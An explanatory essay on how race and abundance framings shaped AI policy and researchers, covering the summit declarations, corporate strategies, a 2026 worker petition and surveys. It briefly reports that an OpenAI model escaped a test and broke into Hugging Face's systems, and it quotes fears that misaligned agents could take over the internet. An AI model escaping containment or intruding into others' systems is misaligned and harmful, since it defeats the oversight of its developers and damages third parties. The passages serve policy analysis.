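The international summits offer the best opportunity to compare official language over time, because governments signed a text at each one.

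| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Refused | Signed |
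| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Main subject | Dangers of the most powerful AI | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Access, growth and skills |

At Bletchley Park, the UK government presented safety as the way to obtain AI's benefits. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023) promises to unlock AI's enormous benefits "by ensuring it remains safe". James and Suleiman's *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023) reported that the United States and China both agreed to the text, and their agreement gave it unusual weight. The signatories wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

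A smaller group went further the next day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as recognising the need for governments and developers to work together. China was not on the list. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

At the Paris summit, safety became one concern among many. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) emphasises inclusion and sustainability in its title, and Business Standard (2025) describes a call for urgent action on inequality as well as a focus on safety and security. JD Vance was more dismissive, telling the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator).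 Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, quotes him saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons, so it would be a mistake to count both refusals as a rejection of safety. Vance attacked heavy regulation, while British officials complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

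A year later, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contained the word "voluntary" ten times but did not contain "safety" or "risk". The signatories took note of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and advice on retraining workers. They also recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The commitments had changed from what developers should do about dangerous systems to what governments could do to spread useful ones. They had not become less enforceable, because the Bletchley text was not legally binding either.

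Support for the declaration continued to grow after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. This is weak evidence that a promise of shared benefits brings countries together better than a warning does, because Bletchley Park was a small meeting with a selective guest list, and countries can easily sign a text that commits them to little. The United States and China signed both the New Delhi declaration and the Bletchley Declaration.

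### What changed the summits

France had chosen the title "AI Action Summit" by mid-2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so Trump's election can't explain why "safety" was dropped from the title. It probably does explain why the United States refused to sign. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presents Vance's speech as part of Trump's forceful new style of diplomacy. Britain, which also refused to sign, had changed government too since the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

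The summit hosts also wanted investment, which gave them good reason to talk about AI's benefits, whatever they thought about its dangers. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the time of the Paris summit. India wanted data centres, and its technology minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). India's summit was also the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Many of the countries that signed there have no company capable of building the most advanced models, and their governments have more use for cheap access to AI than for rules on how to test it.

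American business groups welcomed the change. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift", and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting precautionary regulation. Their approval does not show how much they influenced the speech or the summits.

The new language may still have had some effect of its own. Officials preparing a summit on impact divide the work into subjects such as skills, science and access, so a diplomat who wants a commitment on safety testing has to fit it under one of them. India's programme for the summit had a theme called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI". The Trump administration may have found "secure" easier to accept, since its own AI plan included security testing.

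That effect was probably small compared with those of elections and investment. Governments also continued their safety work outside the declarations. Trump's June order on examining powerful models came less than four months after the New Delhi summit, so the language of opportunity did not prevent it.

### Whether visions of the future narrow the options

Social scientists use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect technology to bring about. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined how such visions might limit what governments consider. They compared texts from three sources:

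- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity
- Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto promises abundance through markets and technology
- the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms and the needs of marginalised communities

They asked the same questions of each text, including what the future looks like, who wins and loses, and how much people can change the outcome. In their reading, all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt one remedy, which is a global off switch for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community action for DAIR.

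Andreessen's version shows how a promise of abundance could rule out safety measures. He believes that more technology can solve every material problem and that everything good follows from growth. If so, a rule that slows growth can only do harm. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that a rule might make growth possible by preventing a disaster. He also treats people who call for caution as enemies of progress, which gives him a reason not to answer their arguments.

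Amodei holds a similar belief that progress is inevitable, but he concludes that people should concentrate on the risks because he expects many of AI's benefits to come anyway. Whether belief in inevitable progress discourages safety work may depend on whether people also think safety is inevitable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same kind of fixed thinking in government policy. Their examples include Trump's 2025 order on AI leadership, the EU's risk categories and the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order. But these policies are very different, so shared fixed thinking can't explain why one government chose tests and another chose deregulation. An earlier study they cite found that China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable, yet developed it in different ways.

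The comparison also uses only one text from each group. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't show how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews as a way to find out. Andreessen's ideas could also reach them through his firm's lobbying and political spending, so a politician who agrees with him may never have read the manifesto.

### Distribution, control and present harms

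One complaint critics make about promises of abundance is that people who argue about how to divide the wealth stop asking whether anyone can control the AI that is supposed to produce it. OpenAI's paper warns about losing control and devotes much of its second half to resilience, but many readers may have missed this. The Decoder's list of key points mentions the wealth fund, taxes, the four-day week and access to AI, but none of the safety proposals. Bloomberg Government's opening paragraph likewise focused on the fund, the safety net and the electricity grid. Journalists might have ignored the safety measures even without a wealth fund to write about, so this coverage is only weak evidence of distraction.

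The other complaint is that promises of abundance are used to excuse harm in the present. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, argues that talk of superabundance "dissolves questions of accountability". He notes that OpenAI wants workers to have a say over AI while journalists and authors are suing the company, and that it links better access for poor communities to building power supplies quickly. He says those communities are the most directly harmed by data centres.

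Salvaggio's most telling comparison is with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports and created a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill, then proposed similar measures for the age of superintelligence. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected to the bill's details or to regulation by a state. Even so, a company that supports a safeguard only in a distant and transformed world has not yet accepted any burden from it.

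Public ownership could also weaken safety rules. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warns that it would tie the public interest to companies' profits. A government that owned shares would have a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. For example, if a testing requirement reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, an $800 billion fund would lose $80 billion, and voters might notice the smaller payment before they noticed the added safety.

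In reply, supporters of public ownership say that it can give people power as well as money. The LPE Project argues that a stake as large as the one Sanders proposes would bring lasting influence over how the companies are run. Sanders's own argument is about control as well as wealth, since he objects to a few billionaires deciding the fate of humanity behind closed doors. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

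A government with 5% of a company would gain from a higher share price but have few votes, so it might acquire the conflict of interest without much control. With 50% it could insist on safety tests, but it would also have much more money to lose. Schneier and his co-author would instead have public institutions develop and run AI models under democratic control, which the Berkman Klein Center describes as a public option. This would avoid the interest in share prices, but the government could still feel pressure to keep up with its rivals.

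Messages about jobs ranked high in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, which suggests that arguments about income can also interest people who would ignore a warning about extinction. The Fulcrum reports that Trump, Vance, Sanders and Governor Newsom have all backed some version of a wealth fund. Few AI safety proposals attract such a varied group. The Hoover Institution mentions polling in which most American workers supported a public AI fund or dividend.

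Someone who wants a dividend from AI may have no opinion about testing models, or may oppose anything that would reduce the payment. No published study appears to have tracked whether people or legislators who are interested in sharing AI's wealth become more or less supportive of controlling it. OpenAI received more than 400 responses to its paper, which is evidence that people wanted to discuss the proposals, but not that the promise of a share had changed their views on safety.

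## How the two framings have moved AI researchers

AI companies can't build their systems without researchers, many of whom worry about AI more than politicians or the public do. Belief in a race has nonetheless led some worried researchers to found or join the competing companies. In 2026, the same belief also led more than a thousand AI workers to ask for a way to slow down. Physicists and defence analysts faced similar choices in the twentieth century.

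### Scientists who joined mistaken races

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on atomic energy. Germany decided against a full bomb project in June 1942, partly because it would have taken too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this, and the Manhattan Project went on to take up 0.4% of US output in its most expensive year.

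Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany didn't have one, he asked to leave. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who later wrote a history of American nuclear planning, describes him as the only scientist to resign for this reason. Officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

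Many scientists joined the bomb project because they feared losing a race with Germany, but they stayed when the race was over. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that those who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, who also worked on the bomb, said decades later that he hadn't reconsidered his reasons after Germany's defeat.

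Ellsberg made a similar mistake. At the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, he worked 70-hour weeks to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, relying on secret estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. He doubted that he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's generous plan. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had only four missiles of this kind. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working "obsessively, on a wrong problem" and had made the real dangers worse.

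Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, sees a warning here for people who work on AI risk. He finds the same long hours, secrecy and sense of mission among them, and worries that they will one day campaign for a crash programme to beat a rival that isn't racing. He advises them to check that a race exists, to be wary of demands for secrecy and not to give up their influence easily. He and a colleague make a similar argument to governments in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

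The parallel fits some AI races better than others. American AI companies can see each other's products, so a researcher at OpenAI has good reason to think that Anthropic is a close competitor. It's much less certain whether China is racing to reach AGI first, and a government project to beat China could repeat Szilárd's mistake.

Szilárd's fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, as Belfield accepts, because Germany did have leading physicists and a weapons programme. The more avoidable failure came later, when the evidence changed and hardly anyone changed course. An AI researcher who had good grounds for believing in a race in 2023 could make the same error by never checking whether those grounds still hold.

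Governments have underestimated rivals too. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In the 1970s Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty against biological weapons, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield counts this as another mistaken race, but it also shows that a country can keep its promise while its rival secretly races ahead. We can't estimate from a few striking cases how often claims about a race are false, since nobody has compiled a matching list of claims that turned out to be true.

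### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December.

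The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because Altman wrote it privately, it is better evidence of his reasons than a press release would be. But he was asking for help from Musk, who was known to fear DeepMind, so he had good reason to stress Google. Lawyers also choose which emails to quote.

Later emails show that the founders had the same fear about each other. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore objected to a structure for OpenAI that might have let Musk become a dictator himself.

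The race also led the founders to think they needed more money. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year and had no chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. The founders had wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, a company driven by profit, but they needed investors to keep up with it. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise more capital.

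### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise might typically apply, the Charter said, when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

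In the basic model of an AI race, a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut its precautions. The Charter clause would put OpenAI in that position towards a rival it trusted. If two companies had both made this promise and trusted each other, they would have little reason to race.

However, the clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to success. A company's leaders will probably find it easier to doubt a competitor's values when helping would mean giving up years of work and most of their expected profits. The clause also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. If two companies are months apart, each can reasonably claim that the other should stop. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause.

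### The argument that someone careful should get there first

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the next year. Amodei later said in an interview that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagreed should go and carry out their own. Anthropic's argument for building the technology its founders feared has three main steps:

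- Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
- Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because weaker ones don't have the same problems.
- A successful, careful company can influence laws and put pressure on its competitors to be careful too.

Amodei calls this last effect a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

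Critics reply that the careful company speeds up the race by attracting investors and talented researchers and by releasing products that force others to respond. Its founders may also be wrong about how careful they will remain. OpenAI began as the responsible alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do things their own way. Each added a competitor, and in the formal models more competitors usually mean a higher risk of disaster.

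The disagreement depends on how much a new competitor raises the risk from every company. Suppose a careless company will certainly build AGI, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A careful company with a 10% risk then enters and has an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 20%. But if the extra competition adds 15 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk rises to 35%, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. If competition adds 10 points, the overall risk stays at 30%.

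Nobody has measured that effect, but Anthropic's record contains evidence for both sides. In 2022 it had a working version of its Claude model and chose not to release it before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In 2023 it published a policy that tied further development to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. They may have done so because of Anthropic's example, or because governments were asking for such policies.

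In early 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. *The AI Race*, an essay on a personal website, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The essay treats this as proof that race framing can override a company's promises. But Anthropic did have competitors that were advancing quickly, so Kaplan's remark is at least as good an example of pressure from real competition as of the effect of calling it a race.

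### The petition to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, workers at the leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international efforts to develop the technology and rules countries would need to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI research.

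The signatories didn't ask for a pause. Dean Ball, a signatory who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that he and most of the other signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's (quoted in thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names that evening. It had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The total later passed 1,350, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition.

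thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate of the share of staff who had signed by that evening:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff, from LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough because some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind, and recruiters and sales staff signed as well as researchers. Many employees may not have seen the petition on its first day or may have been reluctant to sign, so the low shares don't show that most employees disagreed with it.

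Seventy signatories left public comments, and competition was one of their most common themes. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Jon Wolverton, also at Google, thought competition was leading AI companies to do only the minimum on catastrophic risks.

The three researchers disagreed about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown interest in working together on safety. Their belief in a race had persuaded all three to support tools for slowing it, although Moore's condition would be hard to meet if China refused to take part.

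Some signatories hoped the petition would change what people expected of each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at all the companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

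Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but many of the petition's signatories seemed to want to slow down if everyone else did, which would make it a trust dilemma. People escape a trust dilemma by showing each other that they are willing to cooperate, and a petition lets them do that. However, the signatures are only weak evidence of what the signatories' companies would do, and little evidence of intentions in China, because the signatories worked for American companies.

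### How the petition used the promise of a better future

The petition opens with AI's potential to create "a dramatically better future" and presents the option to buy time as a way to realise that potential. It thus makes abundance a reason for caution, as some company leaders have done. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who supported the petition, told followers who favour faster development that she still wanted to eliminate death and disease and would fight a permanent pause.

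Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the petition but objected to this language. He thought the phrase about realising AI's potential made AI sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care, when it could more easily wipe out humanity. He compared the opening to engineers introducing a bridge that might collapse by praising how it could improve commutes.

The blogger thezvi agreed that the petition understated the danger but thought that far fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one. If so, the hopeful language may have widened support for a modest request while making a more drastic one harder to justify. Nobody tested another version, so it is unknown how many people signed because of the hopeful language.

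Others objected to the petition itself. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg opposed it on the same day, although his own chief AI scientist had signed it. He argued that talk of doom and centralised regulation was more dangerous. Some critics suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were falling behind. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that the signatories he knew were sincere and that he had signed because he agreed with the statement.

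### The calls for a slowdown in September

Company leaders went further six weeks later. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until companies had common safety standards. Racing ahead at all costs also seemed to him "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

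Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the petition, resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed at the company, which he thought was trying its best.

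Coxon left, as Rotblat had, but Rotblat did so because the race had turned out not to exist, while Coxon thought it was real and didn't want to contribute to it. Hubinger shares nearly all of Coxon's fears and still accepts the case for a careful company, so believing that a race is dangerous evidently doesn't settle whether a researcher should take part in it.

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

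He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that both sides can verify them.

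Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small example of the race to the top, though neither company promised to slow down alone.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from the models of the time. But he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This matches the theoretical argument that a delay is most useful when researchers have advanced systems to study.

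He began the essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and described how his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Although he saw this potential for abundance and had a personal reason to want it sooner, he still wanted to slow AI development.

Amodei still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He wrote that coordination could give companies time for safety without sacrificing the American lead, and Anthropic's policy chief called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead, but he had already given the government's position that week, saying that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

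### What researchers' own words can show

People's accounts of their motives can show which arguments they knew and found persuasive enough to repeat, but they are less reliable as evidence of what made people act. Rotblat and Ellsberg wrote decades later, when they knew how the races had turned out, and may have remembered their doubts or certainty as stronger than they were. Emails and statements from the time avoid this problem, but the people who wrote them often wanted something from the reader.

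Company leaders also have money at stake. A slowdown that binds everyone could protect a leading company from competitors trying to catch up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk, who quickly endorsed the call, sells Anthropic much of its data centre capacity. None of this proves they were insincere, since people can believe in a policy that also helps them.

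Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements. Coxon gave up his job, and OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the delay was a limited sacrifice. Signing a petition that one's employer has endorsed requires very little sacrifice, although it can still help colleagues discover that they agree.

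The timing also makes it difficult to credit either framing for the change in 2026. AI workers had heard about races and abundance for years. The new developments that summer were a serious incident and signs that AI was accelerating its own development, and many workers gave these as their reasons. The language of a race may have helped explain why companies couldn't slow down alone, but it probably wasn't what alarmed the workers.

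### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach researchers who don't sign petitions or write essays. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them said what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

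| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Researchers were therefore almost evenly divided over whether AI progress should be faster or slower. They agreed much more about safety research, which about 70% thought should be a higher priority. Some must have wanted both faster progress and more safety work.

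About 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Researchers also worried about how the benefits would be shared, with 71% substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make economic inequality worse.

An earlier survey of 524 machine learning researchers, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), also found that more than two-thirds wanted safety to have higher priority. Most opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer opposed work on military logistics. Their views on military AI evidently depended on its use, not only on whether a rival might build it.

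Neither survey asked whether fear of a competitor had changed anyone's work, and both took place before the events of 2026. Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

The 2023 survey did include a randomised test of wording. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two achievements are closely related, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. If the wording of a question can shift researchers' forecasts by 69 years, their willingness to slow down might also depend on whether AI development is described as a race or as a source of abundance. No published survey appears to have tested this on AI researchers.
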